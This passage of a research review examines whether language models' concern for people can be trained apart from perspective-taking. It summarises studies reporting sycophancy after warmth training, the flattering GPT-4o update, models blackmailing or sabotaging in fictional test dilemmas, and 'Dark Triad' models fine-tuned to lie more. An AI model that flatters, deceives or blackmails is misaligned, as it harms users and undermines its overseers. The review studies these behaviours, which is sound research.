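| Simply more empathic | 64.8% | 98.0% |
| More cognitive empathy | 80.4% | 96.4% |
| More affective empathy | 76.8% | 97.2% |
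| More compassionate empathy | 75.6% | 98.4% |

All the copies improved, but a single overall score can't show whether they improved in different ways. The copy trained on cognitive replies might have become better at showing understanding, or it might have picked up the same sympathetic style as the others. Which instruction worked best depends on the judge, and with Gemini as judge the plain instruction did as well as the specific ones. To find out whether the gains were separate, researchers would have to score each copy on all three dimensions and see whether it improved most on the dimension it was trained on.

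Even that would only separate three ways of writing. The replies averaged about 28 words, and none of them required the model to give anything up. The compassionate prompt defined its target as understanding and sharing another's feelings and being moved to help, which combines all three components. Xie and colleagues did not test perspective-taking before or after training.

### Training for warmth

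Training a model to sound kind can make it less useful to the person it is talking to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, so the term refers to expressed warmth rather than concern for others.

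The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap changed when the user added something personal or suggested a wrong answer.

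| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average increase for plain questions. The average increase is still large, adding about 60 per cent to the original error rate. Errors increase most for people who are sad, who may be the least able to spot a mistake.

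Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

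It is less clear which aspect of warmth caused the harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o, which were to keep every fact but also to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. A model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm replies that disagree with the user, as a good therapist sometimes must, and this might teach the model not to do so.

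The study did not measure perspective-taking, so it does not show whether the warm models understood users better or worse than before. They evidently still registered that a user was sad, because the sadness changed their answers. The results are more informative about concern. If a frightened patient believes that he can safely stop taking a drug, a reply that comforts him by agreeing is warm but may kill him. Steering Claude towards "loving" had a similar result. Developers who measure concern by warm wording could therefore raise a model's score while making the model worse for the people it talks to.

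### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that the problem they found already affects deployed systems. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

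Users who have just read a reply can say whether they liked it, but often not whether it was good for them. A man may give a thumbs up to praise for his plan to quit his job, long before he misses a rent payment. Training on such ratings favours a model that predicts what will please people, so it could reward perspective-taking while doing nothing for concern. The OpenAI episode can't establish that this happened, because the company had changed several things at once and wasn't testing either ability.

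### Teaching a model why

Character training aims to shape how a model acts as well as how it sounds. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of character training carry over to unfamiliar situations. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested the models in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal.

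Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced a temptation similar to the one in the test and did not give in. This helped surprisingly little. Training on replies in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better. In the most efficient data, which looked quite different from the test, a *user* faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to get something reasonable, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

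| Training data | Size (millions of tokens, or word pieces) | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| AI resists and reasons about its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 | about 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The advice data also gave the best result on a broader automated audit. The conversations that resembled the test improved the test score but did not make the model behave much better elsewhere.

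The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many just showed an AI staying calm in a hard conversation or setting a reasonable limit. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the opposite possibility, the worry that models trained on many accounts of malicious AI will imitate the behaviour described.

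Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations less like the test. They also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, and that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model acting as Claude, which it doesn't always do.

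It is also uncertain whether the training produced concern. In one sample of its reasoning, the trained model considers blackmailing an executive called Kyle and rejects this as "manipulative and unethical". It objects to violating his privacy and notes that the emails could destroy his marriage, but it spends more words on the company's right to replace it and the importance of human oversight. A rule against blackmail, obedience to the company and concern for Kyle would all lead to the same choice. A better test would be a case where the company's rules allow something that would badly hurt him.

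Kutasov and colleagues did not report perspective-taking scores from before and after training. The sample transcript suggests that the model still understood Kyle well enough to see how it could hurt him, which developers would want if they were training concern without changing perspective-taking. However, a single transcript can't show this as reliably as a test would.

### Compassion for animals

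In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) aimed at something closer to concern. They describe a compassionate model as one that consistently chooses what creates welfare and avoids harm, widely rather than for a favoured few. They chose animals partly because developers' usual training includes little about them, which makes the effects of new data easier to see.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents, such as reports by invented research projects, in which considering animals' welfare leads to good results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then answered 26 questions about situations such as farming, city planning and meeting an unknown species. Another model judged the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they considered the animals' interests and offered a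 less harmful option. The researchers repeated the test after further training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Further unrelated training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. They also supplied about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. In a model that had never learned to follow instructions, ordinary training in answering questions raised the score from 10.2 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent, so the test doesn't measure only compassion.

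Compassion also appeared to spread to people, whom the documents never mentioned. The model scored higher on 15 questions about compassion for humans and related behaviour than a copy trained on documents about urban density (p = .007), and still did after further training (p = .009). This is encouraging if it holds up, because a concern analogue that covered only the beings in its training data would be of little use. But the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and used a single small model.

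The researchers deliberately left moral instructions out of the documents and presented concern for welfare as a way to improve efficiency and innovation. This raises a more basic doubt, because a model could learn from it that kindness is to its own advantage. In the formula for the sales assistant, that would change the model's beliefs about its own payoff and leave λ, the weight on others' welfare, at zero. Such a model would write compassionate advice as long as it saw no conflict with its own payoff. It would fail to protect a farmer's hens if repairing their fan cost money and brought no return.

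The test also gives credit for acknowledging that animals can feel pain. A model that learned to attribute more feeling to fish would score higher even if it gave no more weight to feelings than before. This could still improve its choices, but the change would be in what the model believes about other minds.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in general ability, resistance to misuse or acceptance of correction. They did not test whether the model became better or worse at working out what people or animals believe and want.

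### Training models to be callous

Researchers can also train in the opposite direction. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned towards three antisocial traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). In a task that offered chances to lie, models without this fine-tuning told deceptive lies 34 per cent of the time and were honest when it benefited someone else 80 per cent of the time. The rate of deceptive lies was about 51 per cent for the psychopathic models and 54 per cent for the narcissistic ones, and the rate of honesty that benefited someone else was about 67 and 60 per cent respectively.

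The psychopathic versions resemble the fraudster, but they could also be lying more because they are copying a style or no longer following the rules of the task. Researchers would have better evidence that training had lowered only concern if such a model still did as well as the original on questions about what its victims believe and feel, and chose to hurt them for little or no gain to itself.

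### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained one set of models on concern and another on perspective-taking, then tested each set on both abilities. The ReSource project did this with people. It would be easier with language models because researchers can start every group from the same network.

Researchers could make 30 copies of a model and divide them into three groups. One group of ten would learn concern from choices in which helping someone sets back an assigned goal. For example, a copy with a target number of refunds to issue might be told that a pensioner has paid twice, that she will go without heating until the money arrives, and that her refund will take twice as long to process as an ordinary one. The text would state her situation, as Jones and colleagues did when they told boys how a victim felt, so a copy could do well without getting better at working out what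 people feel or need. Some examples should involve people who need no help, or help that would set back the goal too much for the good it would do. Otherwise the copies might learn to abandon their task whenever another person is involved.

Another ten copies would learn perspective-taking from questions about what characters in stories believe, want and feel. Half of the stories would follow people like the nurse, who use their understanding of others to help them, and half would follow people like the fraudster, who use it to cheat them. The copies would be rewarded only for correct answers. The last ten copies would get the same amount of practice with outdated maps and photographs, as a control, because Sahin and colleagues found that a model used largely the same parts for old photographs as for false beliefs. If these copies improved at perspective-taking as much as the copies trained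 on it, the training would have taught a more general skill.

All 30 copies would take both tests before and after training, on material unlike anything they had practised. The perspective-taking questions should be hard enough that the original model gets perhaps half of them right, to avoid the ceiling effect in the question about Bob. The concern test should score choices that require different levels of sacrifice, and researchers should use a separate conversation to check each copy's estimate of how the person would fare. They could also train a probe for users' emotions on each copy, like that of Bollepally and colleagues, to see whether concern training had changed what the model represents about people.

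| Copies trained on concern | Copies trained on perspective-taking | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only concern rises | Only perspective-taking rises | Strong evidence for separability |
| Only concern rises | Both rise | Developers can train concern alone, but better perspective-taking brings some concern with it |
| Both rise | Only perspective-taking rises | Developers can train perspective-taking alone, but training concern also improves understanding |
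| Both rise | Both rise, in the same proportion | Evidence against separability |
| Concern rises, perspective-taking falls | Perspective-taking rises, concern falls | Evidence against a single ability, but each gain has a cost |
| Concern doesn't rise | Perspective-taking doesn't rise | The training failed and the test is uninformative |

Real results will be less tidy. Both scores may rise a little in every group as the copies get used to the format, so comparing the groups with each other is more useful than comparing them with their starting point. Suppose every copy starts at 50 on both tests. The concern group ends at 70 on concern and 53 on perspective-taking, and the perspective-taking group ends at 54 on concern and 68 on perspective-taking. Both scores have risen in both groups, but the concern group is ahead on concern and behind on perspective-taking. By Schmidt and Biafora's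 argument, no single quantity can produce that pattern. If the concern group had instead ended at 70 on concern and 68 on perspective-taking, and the other group at 60 and 59, one shared ability that grew more in the concern group would be enough to explain the results.

A finding of no change is informative only if the measurement is precise. An average that moved by 1 point, with an interval from −8 to 10, is compatible with a sizeable effect. The number of separate training runs matters as much as the number of questions, because two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models. For example, Carauleanu and colleagues' five runs with Gemma had a standard deviation of about 7 points.

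Two extensions would address problems in the existing studies. Researchers could put all the copies through ordinary instruction training and test them again, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents lost their advantage after such training. They could also impair perspective-taking in some copies before teaching them concern, for instance by disabling the heads that track outdated beliefs. Studies of brain injuries in adults cannot test whether concern needs perspective-taking to develop, because the injuries occur after concern has already formed. If the impaired copies learned to favour people's welfare as readily as the other copies when the text stated those people's needs, concern in a language model would not depend on intact perspective-taking, even while it was forming.
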